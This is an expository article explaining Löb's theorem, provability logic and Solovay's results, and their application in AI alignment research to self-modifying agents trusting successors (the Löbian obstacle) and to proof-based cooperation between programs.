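# Löb's theorem and provability logic in AI alignment: self-trusting agents and proof-based cooperation

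## What do Löb's theorem and provability logic say?

Martin Löb, a logician then at the University of Leeds, published Löb's theorem in 1955. Roughly, the theorem is that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove the statement "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. Provability logic, which took shape in the 1970s, is a modal logic whose operator means "there is a proof that" instead of "necessarily". Both subjects belonged to the foundations of mathematics until 2012 and 2013, when a small group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, encountered the theorem in two problems about machines that reason by proof.

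One problem is whether a machine can trust a machine it builds. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving that the tank will hold. It considers replacing itself with a faster successor that will do the same job under the same rule. The successor will meet situations that nobody has listed in advance, so the program cannot check its future actions one at a time and needs a general argument. The obvious argument has two steps. First, the successor will open a valve only if it has a proof that the tank will hold. Second, if there is such a proof, the tank will hold. The program would then conclude that the successor is safe. Löb's theorem prevents the program from making the second step when the successor's proofs come from a system as strong as the program's own. The MIRI group called this the Löbian obstacle.

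The other problem is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher score whatever the other player does, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 apiece instead of 3. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a version in which the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each copy's move depends on a proof about the other's, so it is not obvious that either search will succeed. By Löb's theorem both searches succeed, and the two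 copies cooperate.

Both problems involve inferring φ from "φ has a proof". To see what is wrong with this inference, and when it is harmless, we first need a way to state it inside arithmetic.

### Proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …. A few of its axioms govern "the next number", addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms because it contains one induction axiom for each property that a formula of its language can express. Even so, a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is an axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by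 a rule of logic, so checking a proof is mechanical too.

PA is about numbers and has no words for "formula" or "proof", so in 1931 Kurt Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers. Each symbol of the language gets a number, which makes a formula a list of numbers. One way to turn a list into a single number is to use its entries as exponents of successive primes. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the list. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. Since checking proofs is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers x and y exactly when x codes a proof of the formula coded by y. The notation □φ means "there is a number x that codes a proof of φ in PA". □φ is therefore an ordinary arithmetical statement that a number with a certain checkable property exists.

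If φ has a proof, PA can check it line by line and so prove □φ. If φ has no proof, □φ is false, but PA may be unable to prove this, because it would need an argument covering infinitely many candidate proofs. Most of what follows depends on this asymmetry.

Logicians have boiled down the facts about □ that they need to three, the derivability conditions:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
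3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Condition 2 formalizes the fact that a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be joined, with one added line, into a proof of ψ. Condition 1 is a fact about PA as seen from outside, and condition 3 is the same fact turned into a theorem of PA. Condition 1 applies only once PA has proved φ, whereas condition 3 is a conditional that PA proves whether or not φ has a proof. Conditions 1 and 2 together give the frequently used rule that whenever PA proves φ → ψ, it also proves □φ → □ψ.

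The three conditions hold for the straightforward arithmetical description of provability, but not for every formula that picks out the provable sentences. In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser devised an alternative provability formula, roughly "there is a proof of φ, and no smaller number codes a proof of not-φ". For a consistent system it picks out exactly the same sentences as □, yet PA can prove its own "consistency" when Rosser's formula expresses it. What a system can prove about its proofs therefore depends on how the arithmetic describes them.

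The last tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) that expresses a property of code numbers, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ A(the code of D). People often read D as "I have property A". This reading helps, but the lemma guarantees only that the two sentences are provably equivalent, and so have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing.

*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) constructs a sentence L equivalent to □L → φ, for a chosen φ. Let s(k, l) be the function that takes the code k of an expression containing the variable a, replaces a throughout with the numeral for l, and returns the code of the result. Let f be the code of the formula "if the formula with code s(a, a) has a proof, then φ". Replacing a with the numeral for f gives the sentence "if the formula with code s(f, f) has a proof, then φ". By the definition of s, this sentence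 has code s(f, f), so it refers to its own code without containing a copy of itself. This sentence is L, and PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ).

### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

Gödel applied the lemma to unprovability. Let G be a sentence for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by condition 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that it has no proof. Now let ⊥ be a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency of PA is then the statement ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that PA, if consistent, cannot prove this statement.

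In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin considered the opposite case, a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. "Is this formula provable or independent", he asked. Intuition doesn't settle the question, because both answers seem coherent. If H has a proof, it is true, and if it has none, it is false. In *The Henkin Sentence*, Halbach and Visser (2014) call it "an almost whimsical question" that might just as well never have come up.

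Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula one uses for provability. Henkin supplied the simplest examples himself. Let t be a term that denotes the code of the sentence "t is different from t, and t has a proof". This sentence is refutable because it says that t differs from itself. The formula "x is different from t, and x has a proof" therefore still holds of exactly the provable sentences, since this is the only sentence it excludes. But applying the formula to t gives the same refutable sentence, which thus expresses its own "provability". A similar construction with "x equals t, or x has a proof" gives a provable sentence. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that neither formula really expresses provability, because "provable or equal to t" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the same sentences fall under both. He wanted an answer for the formula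 that expresses provability directly.

Löb gave it in four pages the following year. For every sentence φ:

*If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.*

Löb's theorem implies that Henkin's sentence H is provable, since PA proves H ↔ □H and hence □H → H. Löb's first version covered only Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested stating the result in general. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

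The proof uses the sentence L built above. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of these lines in turn:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □L → □(□L → φ). Line 1 gives L → (□L → φ); conditions 1 and 2 put a box on both sides.
3. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), which is condition 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → □□L, which is condition 3.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
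7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ.
8. L, because line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □L, by condition 1, since PA has now proved L.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ and show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The supposition is used only at line 7, where it lets us replace "φ has a proof" with "φ". L then follows, because it is equivalent to line 7.

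The same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb included in his paper at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. If B is true, then A is true. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is too. Since A can be any sentence, every sentence is true. This paradox, now usually called Curry's, relies on the principle that if a sentence is true, then what it states is the case, which seems undeniable. The corresponding principle for provability is □φ → φ, which PA does not prove for every φ. In PA, the reasoning therefore leads not to a contradiction but to Löb's theorem, that PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ.

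The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. In that case, □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. So, by Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

### Believing what one proves

PA is still trustworthy. Nearly all mathematicians take it to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. If they are right, a person or program that believes φ on finding a proof of φ in PA will never adopt a false belief by doing so, and every statement of the form □φ → φ is true. Together, these statements are called the soundness schema, which is the claim that PA's proofs are reliable, stated one sentence at a time.

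PA cannot prove the schema. By Löb's theorem, it proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ, and then the conditional is trivial, since anything implies a statement already proved. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, even though the statement seems to be a modest claim about PA with hardly any number theory in it.

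The rule applies only once someone has a proof of φ, and φ is then already a theorem, so no further principle is needed. The conditional is about proofs that nobody has seen. A mathematician can therefore work in PA for a lifetime without needing the soundness schema, but the program in the chemical plant needs it immediately because it has to judge a successor by proofs that the successor has not yet found.

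The structures that satisfy PA's axioms give some intuition for the failure. The axioms hold of the ordinary natural numbers, but also of other structures that contain all the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than every one of them. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". No genuine proof corresponds to this element, since the code of a genuine proof is an ordinary number. But PA's axioms don't rule out such elements, so within PA, □φ does not guarantee that φ has a genuine proof.

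Gödel noted in 1933 that □φ → φ cannot be a theorem for every φ, because the instance for a contradiction would be a consistency proof. Löb's theorem goes further, showing that PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. Someone who trusts PA can add the whole soundness schema as new axioms. The resulting stronger system proves that PA is sound but cannot prove its own soundness.

### The logic GL

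The derivability conditions look so much like the axioms of a modal logic that it is a little surprising how long it took anyone to treat them as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the first person to write Löb's result as a modal principle was Timothy Smiley, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic at all. Serious work began around 1970. The system that came out of it is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters p, q and so on, the usual connectives, ⊥ and □. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies together with

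- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and
- □(□A → A) → □A.

The provability logic GL has two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from a theorem A, infer □A. Its second axiom is the formalized version of Löb's theorem, and Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves every instance of it.

Condition 3 is not on the list because it can be derived from the rest, by an argument of Dick de Jongh. Let B stand for A ∧ □A. Then A → (□B → B) is provable, because □B implies □A, and A and □A together make up B. So □A implies □(□B → B), which implies □B by Löb's axiom. Since □B implies □□A, it follows that □A → □□A.

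GL also lacks □A → A, which is a basic law in most logics of knowledge, where it means "if one knows A, then A is true". Adding this law would make GL inconsistent. The law gives □⊥ → ⊥, the second rule then gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's axiom gives □⊥, which together with the first formula gives ⊥.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures exactly the modal principles of provability that PA can prove. A modal formula becomes a sentence of arithmetic when each letter is replaced by an arithmetical sentence and □ is read as provability in PA. GL proves a modal formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained from it in this way. One direction is easy, because the axioms of GL are facts that PA can prove about □. The other is hard, because Solovay had to construct, for each formula that GL does not prove, arithmetical sentences that turn it into a sentence PA does not prove. For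 example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is an arithmetical sentence S for which PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S. Any such S is undecidable in PA, because if PA proved S or ¬S, it would also prove □S or □¬S by condition 1.

The theorem is useful in practice because an algorithm can decide which formulas GL proves, whereas no algorithm can decide which sentences PA proves. The problem is hard in the worst case (PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input), but the formulas of interest are often short. The same logic is also correct for any system that contains a certain weak fragment of PA and proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with this checkable property", so a reader who prefers a stronger theory can usually substitute it for PA and keep the modal reasoning unchanged.

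### Solving self-referring equations

The diagonal lemma guarantees that sentences like G, H and L exist, but it does not show how to express them without self-reference. The modal fixed point theorem, which de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in the mid-1970s, does. Let A(p) be a modal formula in which every occurrence of p lies inside some box. Then there is a formula B, without p and with no letters beyond those of A, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). This B is unique up to provable equivalence.

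The three sentences met so far are instances.

| Equation | Solution |
|---|---|
| Gödel: p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
| Henkin: p ↔ □p | ⊤ (any provable statement) |
| Löb: p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q |

So Gödel's sentence G is provably equivalent to the consistency of PA, and Henkin's sentence is provably equivalent to 0 = 0. The third row can be checked by hand. Substituting □q → q for p on the right-hand side gives □(□q → q) → q. By Löb's axiom, □(□q → q) implies □q, and the converse holds because q implies □q → q. The right-hand side is therefore equivalent to □q → q. This means that the sentence L in Löb's proof is provably equivalent to the soundness statement □φ → φ.

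The condition about boxes is essential. Without it, an equation can have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or be solved by every sentence, like p ↔ p. To prove uniqueness, suppose that p and q both solve the equation, so that p ↔ A(p) and q ↔ A(q) are provable. Assume □(p ↔ q). Because the letter occurs in A only inside boxes, provable equivalence is enough to swap p for q there, so A(p) ↔ A(q), and hence p ↔ q. This proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q), so p ↔ q is provable by Löb's theorem.

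Barasz and colleagues show that this uniqueness carries over to arithmetic. If PA proves that two of its sentences satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves them equivalent, however they were constructed. When programs act on proofs about one another, their moves satisfy such equations, with the opponent's moves inside boxes. The equations therefore determine exactly one outcome, whatever the programming language or coding style.

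### A chain of worlds

The usual way to calculate with a modal logic such as GL without writing out derivations goes back to Saul Kripke. It uses a collection of "worlds" and a relation that fixes which worlds each world "sees". □A is true at a world when A is true at every world it sees. Different logics correspond to different conditions on the relation. GL requires that if u sees v and v sees w, then u sees w, and that no path from world to world goes on forever. The second condition implies that no world sees itself, since a path could otherwise repeat that world forever.

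The simplest useful example is a chain of worlds 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, where world n sees all the lower worlds and nothing else. Every path leads down and stops at world 0 at the latest. World 0 sees no worlds, so every statement of the form □A is true there, because there is no visible world where A is false. In particular, □⊥ is true at world 0, although ⊥ is false at every world. Every higher world sees world 0, where ⊥ is false, so □⊥ is false at all the higher worlds.

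□□⊥ is true at a world when □⊥ is true at every world it sees. World 0 sees no worlds, so □□⊥ is again vacuously true there. World 1 sees only world 0, where □⊥ is true, so □□⊥ is true at world 1. Every world from 2 up sees world 1, where □⊥ is false, so □□⊥ is false at all of them. Each further box makes the formula true at one more world.

| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
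| 0 | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 and above | false | false | true | false |

Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, can be shown to hold on the chain for any A by induction. Suppose that □(□A → A) is true at world n, so that □A → A holds at every world below n. No worlds lie below world 0, so □A is vacuously true there, and hence A is true. At world 1, □A is true because A holds at world 0, so A is true there too. Continuing in this way up to world n − 1 shows that A holds at every world below n, so □A is true at n.

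PA proves a formula without letters, such as those in the table, exactly when the formula is true at every world of the chain. This follows from Solovay's theorem and a result Krister Segerberg proved in 1971, that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite tree of the right kind. In such a tree, the truth of a letterless formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest path out of that world, so the chain covers every case. The □⊥ and □¬□⊥ columns agree throughout, so PA proves that the two formulas are equivalent. This equivalence formalizes Gödel's second theorem, that if PA could prove its own consistency, it would be inconsistent.

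The chain also shows whether a letterless formula is true as a statement about the natural numbers. Since PA is sound, □⊥, □□⊥ and the longer formulas of this kind are all false, and each becomes false at some point as one goes up the chain. A letterless formula's actual truth value is therefore the one it settles on going up the chain. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ fails at world 0 and holds at every world above it, so it is true but unprovable. Adding it as an axiom removes world 0 from the chain. World 1 is then the lowest, and ¬□□⊥ is false there, so the stronger system still cannot prove ¬□□⊥, which amounts to its own consistency.

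## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not trust an equally strong successor?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the chemical-plant problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft that MIRI released in October 2013. An agent "tiles" if it approves a successor built on the same principles as itself, which approves another, and so on without limit, like tiles repeating across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent that must act on proofs cannot approve even the first such successor.

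### The rule and the successor

The first agent, A1, has a goal G that each outcome either meets or fails to meet. A1 reasons in a formal system T, which contains PA and a complete description of A1's deterministic surroundings. For each possible action b, the sentence do(b) means that b happens. A1 performs b only after proving do(b) → G in T. This rule permits actions but never requires them, and an agent that finds no proofs does nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also accept outcomes in which nothing important happens, and G includes those outcomes here to keep the formulas short.

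One of A1's possible actions is to build a second agent, A0, with the same goal, rule and system T. A0 might be faster, or able to run when A1 cannot. Under its rule, A1 may build A0 only after proving do(build A0) → G.

A1 does not know which actions A0 will take, and it should not need to know. If A1 could work out each of A0's moves beforehand, it would gain little by building A0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had noticed how hard it is to write a character cleverer than the author. In the formal setting, the principle means that A1 reasons about A0's actions only in general terms ("every action that A0 takes…") and never one at a time. The derivation A1 needs is then short:

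1. For every action b, if A0 does b, then □(do(b) → G).
2. For every action b, □(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G).
3. For every action b, if A0 does b, then G.
4. do(build A0) → G.

A1 can prove line 1 by reading A0's program and checking that A0 acts only after finding a proof of the right kind. Line 3 follows because if A0 does b, then do(b) → G has a proof by line 1 and is therefore true by line 2. Since do(b) is also true, so is G. Line 4 follows because line 3 applies if A0 acts, and nothing important happens if it never acts.

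The problem is line 2, which states that T's proofs about A0's actions are reliable. A1 has to prove this line in T itself. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G) for a particular b only if T already proves do(b) → G. A1 can therefore prove line 2 only for actions it could have approved without A0's help. A1 needs T to be sound only for statements of the form do(b) → G, but this doesn't help because Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately.

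Line 2 also contains a variable, since it covers every b. Local reflection is the schema □φ → φ for single sentences. Uniform reflection extends this to formulas with variables, so that for every number n, if φ(n) has a proof, then φ(n) holds. An agent that chooses among infinitely many actions needs the uniform form. The uniform form is stronger than the schema of the previous section, so T cannot prove it either. In the rest of this section, "soundness schema" means the uniform form.

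### Two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an example in which an agent has to fill two registers with numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. A correct pair earns $20, leaving the registers alone earns $0, and a wrong pair costs $1000. A1 could work out that the answer is 2 and 6, but suppose it has to decide whether to build A0 before doing so, as it would with a harder problem. A0 will write a pair only after proving that the pair has the right sum and product.

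Suppose A1 tries to prove that A0 will not write 3 and 5. A1 can prove in T that this answer is wrong, because the sum is 8 but the product is 15, not 12. It must also show that T contains no proof of 3 × 5 = 12. Since T proves that 3 × 5 = 15, such a proof would make T inconsistent, so A1 would have to show that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot do this in T unless T is inconsistent. A1 therefore cannot prove, from A0's rule alone, that A0 will not write 3 and 5.

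If T is sound, A0 will never write a wrong pair, so building A0 is safe and A1's rule prevents a good action. A1 could avoid the problem here by running A0's program to the end, because T can verify any finite calculation, but then A1 would already have the answer and would not need A0.

A1 has the same difficulty trusting its own future self as it has trusting A0. Suppose A1 has to justify leaving itself switched on overnight. Tomorrow's A1 will act on proofs in the same system T that today's A1 has not seen.

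The Löbian obstacle is easy to confuse with another limit on self-improvement. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no computable checker that always returns a verdict can approve every real improvement to an agent and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that refers to its own code and is not an improvement if the checker approves it. This limit applies to a checker that must judge any program it is given, but A1 can consider only successors whose code is easy to reason about. The Löbian obstacle blocks even a successor that A1 designed and understands completely.

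### Trust that runs downwards

A1 can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T+1 be T with the soundness schema for T added as axioms. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that these axioms are arguably natural to accept once one accepts T. If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 in T, line 2 is an axiom for A1 and the derivation goes through. But A0 faces the original problem when it wants a successor of its own.

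Starting with a stronger theory only postpones the problem. T+2 is T+1 with the soundness schema for T+1 added, T+3 adds the schema for T+2, and so on. An agent that reasons in T+5 can build one that reasons in T+4, which can build one that reasons in T+3, until the fifth successor reasons in T and has no added soundness schema to justify trusting a successor of its own.

Adding infinitely many layers does not solve the problem. Let T+ω be the system with all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers, and ω is the first ordinal after them. T+ω proves the soundness of T+n for each finite n, so an agent that reasons in T+ω could approve a successor that reasons in T+1,000,000, but not one that reasons in T+ω. Any successor it builds this way uses some T+n with n finite, and from there the chain has at most n steps left.

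An agent that reasons in T+(ω+1) can have a successor in T+ω, but that successor faces the same choice one generation later. Starting from a larger ordinal leads to the same result, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. The first agent can therefore arrange a chain of successors of any finite length, but not an endless one.

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved a general theorem that applies to this ladder and to every other arrangement of theories a program could produce. A Π3 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", followed by something a computer can check. A theory is Π3-sound if every Π3 statement it proves is true. According to the theorem, no program can list an endless sequence of theories, all containing a weak basic arithmetic, in which the first is Π3-sound and each proves that the next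 is Π3-sound. In a known, deterministic world, if each agent in an endless line computed the design of the next, a program could list their theories, so the theorem would apply to them.

Let D be the statement that a forbidden sequence exists, and suppose that D is true. If we drop the first theory from such a sequence, each remaining theory still proves that the next is Π3-sound, and this fact is a true Π2 statement (one of the form "for every x there is a y…"). The first theory is Π3-sound, so it is consistent with every true Π2 statement, including this one. It also proves that the second theory is Π3-sound, so it is consistent with the shortened sequence being forbidden too. D is therefore consistent with basic arithmetic. This argument shows that basic arithmetic together with D proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the combination is inconsistent, so D is false.

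The theorem does not hold for weaker kinds of trust. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smorynski and Robert Solovay independently showed that there is an infinite computable sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed another in which each theory proves that the next is Π2-sound, but each theory contains a false axiom, which states, among other things, that a certain fragment of PA proves a false statement of a simple kind. Proving that a successor's theory is consistent can be enough for an agent whose goal is only that something never happens, and some remedies for the obstacle rely on partial trust in place of full trust.

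### What the successor loses

When an agent in T+1 hands over to one in T, the successor can also prove less about the world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the loss with Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein introduced in 1944. A sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that 23 becomes 2^(2²) + 2² + 2 + 1. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in powers of 3 in the same way, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it. The sequence continues like this, with the base rising by 1 at each step, and stops if it reaches 0.

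Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, and the first few terms are as follows.

| Base | Number | Base replaced by ω |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an enormously long time, but the ordinals in the right-hand column fall. Rathjen (2014) explains in *Goodstein's theorem revisited* that changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged and subtracting 1 lowers it. Since no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, the numbers must eventually reach 0. The argument works for every starting number.

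For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends, because one could in principle calculate it to the end and PA can verify the calculation. The sequence starting from 4 takes a number of steps with more than a hundred million digits, but there are also much shorter proofs that it ends. The ordinals in the table all lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence ends.

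With the soundness schema added, PA can go from proving that each sequence ends to proving that all of them do. Gentzen's result can be carried out inside PA, according to *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020). PA therefore proves that for every n, PA proves that the sequence starting from n ends. The schema supplies the remaining step, from "PA proves it" to "it is true", for all n at once. The variable in the schema is essential here, because neither the schema for single sentences nor the statement that PA is consistent is strong enough to prove that all the sequences end.

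Goodstein's original version of the theorem let the base grow by any amount at each step. Kripke (2021), in *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic*, stresses that this version is equivalent to induction up to ε₀. By a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy, adding the soundness schema to PA is equivalent to adding this same induction. A successor without the schema therefore loses much more than one theorem about sequences. Suppose that A1 reasons in PA plus the schema and manages a computer on which any user may start a Goodstein sequence. A1 can prove that every such job will finish. Its successor in PA can prove this for any particular job, but it cannot prove the general guarantee, and under the proof rule it may not take any action that depends on that guarantee.

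### What the argument assumes

The obstacle depends on A1 acting only on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents approve their successors. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers heuristic estimators, procedures that revise a numerical estimate as they meet new arguments, and finds it plausible that one could trust itself. It could raise its estimate on learning that a good argument for a large value exists, without seeing the argument, because it can withdraw an estimate later, which is not possible with a theorem.

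An agent that relies on belief instead of formal proof can still face the problem, because Löb's theorem holds for any operator that satisfies the three derivability conditions, given sentences that can refer to themselves. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy these conditions, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of them become inconsistent once self-referring sentences are allowed. In the logics of knowledge, the cause is the law □A → A, which GL must also omit to stay consistent. One of the logics of belief replaces this law with the assumption that one never believes a contradiction, which is still enough to make it inconsistent.

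The derivation also requires A1 to trust proofs that it will never see. If A0 had to submit each proof before acting, A1 could check it directly and would not need a soundness schema. But A0 would then have to wait for A1 at every step, which defeats the purpose of a faster or independent successor. Limiting the length of A0's proofs also avoids the theorem in principle. For any fixed length k, T can prove □_k φ → φ by checking the finitely many candidate proofs. Either one of them proves φ, or none does and □_k φ is false. But proving it this way requires A1 to perform A0's entire search in advance. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a construction for self-improving systems that requires only approximate trust in the successor over a bounded period.

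The obstacle arises even though A1's world is known and deterministic, so better sensors or a better model of the plant would not remove it. In a realistic world, an agent that acts only on proofs would run into trouble much sooner. Bill Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent's proofs about its environment rest on assumed probabilities for what it will observe, and that even its memory may be corrupted. An agent that demanded an unconditional proof that the tank will hold would never open a valve, whether or not it had a successor. It could instead prove statements about probabilities, such as "the tank will hold with probability at least 0.999". But if the successor, A0, reaches these statements by proof in the same system, A1 still has to pass from "A0 proved that the probability is high" to "the probability is high", and Löb's theorem blocks this step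 just as it blocks line 2.

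## Which logical systems let an agent trust its successors?

Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem limits any remedy for the Löbian obstacle. If a program can list an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound, the theories are not sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft nevertheless describes two infinite sequences of agents in which each approves the next. One uses theories that prove a false statement, and the other restricts the goals that an agent can pass on.

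### A line of theories with no provable end

ZFC is the standard set theory, in which mathematicians can carry out almost all their work. Let ψ(n) be the statement that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by checking finitely many candidates, but it cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would be a proof that ZFC is consistent.

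The agents in the line use theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Uₙ has the axioms of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (if Uₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

Each theory's axioms mention the next theory, without end. The diagonal lemma makes this definition legitimate, because it allows the program that lists all the axioms to refer to its own code. Agent n approves its successor as follows:

1. Agent n reasons in Uₙ, and agent n + 1 will reason in Uₙ₊₁.
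2. Agent n proves ψ(n) by calculation.
3. From ψ(n) and the axioms of Uₙ, it derives the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁.
4. The schema lets it pass from "agent n + 1 proved that its action is safe" to "the action is safe", so it can build agent n + 1.

Agent n + 1 repeats these steps with ψ(n + 1). No agent ever needs the soundness schema for its own theory.

To see why the theories are consistent, suppose that ZFC contained a contradiction and that x were the first number to code one. Then ψ(x) would be false, so the extra axioms of U_x would have no effect and U_x would amount to PA. The theory before it would be PA with one soundness schema, the theory before that would have two, and U₀ would have x of them, as in the finite ladder of the previous section. If ZFC is consistent, some structures satisfy its axioms but contain a nonstandard number that "codes" a contradiction, and in those structures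 the sequence of theories is a ladder of this kind.

The drawback is that, by Löb's theorem, every theory in the line proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let D be the statement that ψ fails somewhere, and let S be the statement that every Uₙ proves D. Suppose PA proves S. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it also proves S, and therefore proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves D. If ψ(n) holds, the axiom of Uₙ gives D. If ψ(n) fails, D is true by definition. Each Uₙ can therefore prove D by cases, so S is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

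### Parametric polymorphism

The other line of agents uses a single theory throughout. Its method, parametric polymorphism, comes from Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with MIRI. In programming, a parametrically polymorphic function is written once for an unspecified type of data and works for every type. Fallenstein's version uses an unspecified number in place of the type.

Take a sound theory T and add a constant κ (kappa), which stands for some natural number that the axioms leave open. The theory T[κ] has the axioms of T and, for every formula φ, the axiom

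if κ > 0 and T[κ] proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Here φ may also contain other variables, as in the uniform soundness schema. The axiom refers to proofs in T[κ] itself, but a proof of φ(κ) yields only φ(κ − 1). T[κ] therefore does not prove its own soundness schema, which Löb's theorem would forbid.

Every theorem of T[κ] is true whatever number κ stands for, by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so all theorems are true. If all theorems are true for some number n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1, because they state only that theorems hold for n. So all theorems are true for n + 1 too.

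To use this theory, an agent needs a goal that also mentions κ. In the chemical plant, let G(κ) be "the tank holds for the next κ steps", and let the agent act only after proving do(b) → G(κ) in T[κ]. Suppose that building a successor takes one step, and that the agent can check directly that the tank holds during it. The agent then reasons:

1. If κ = 0, G(κ) covers no steps and is trivially true.
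2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only after proving in T[κ] that the tank will hold for κ steps from its own starting time.
3. By the new axiom, the tank will hold for κ − 1 of those steps.
4. Together with the step spent on building, this makes κ steps, so G(κ) is true.

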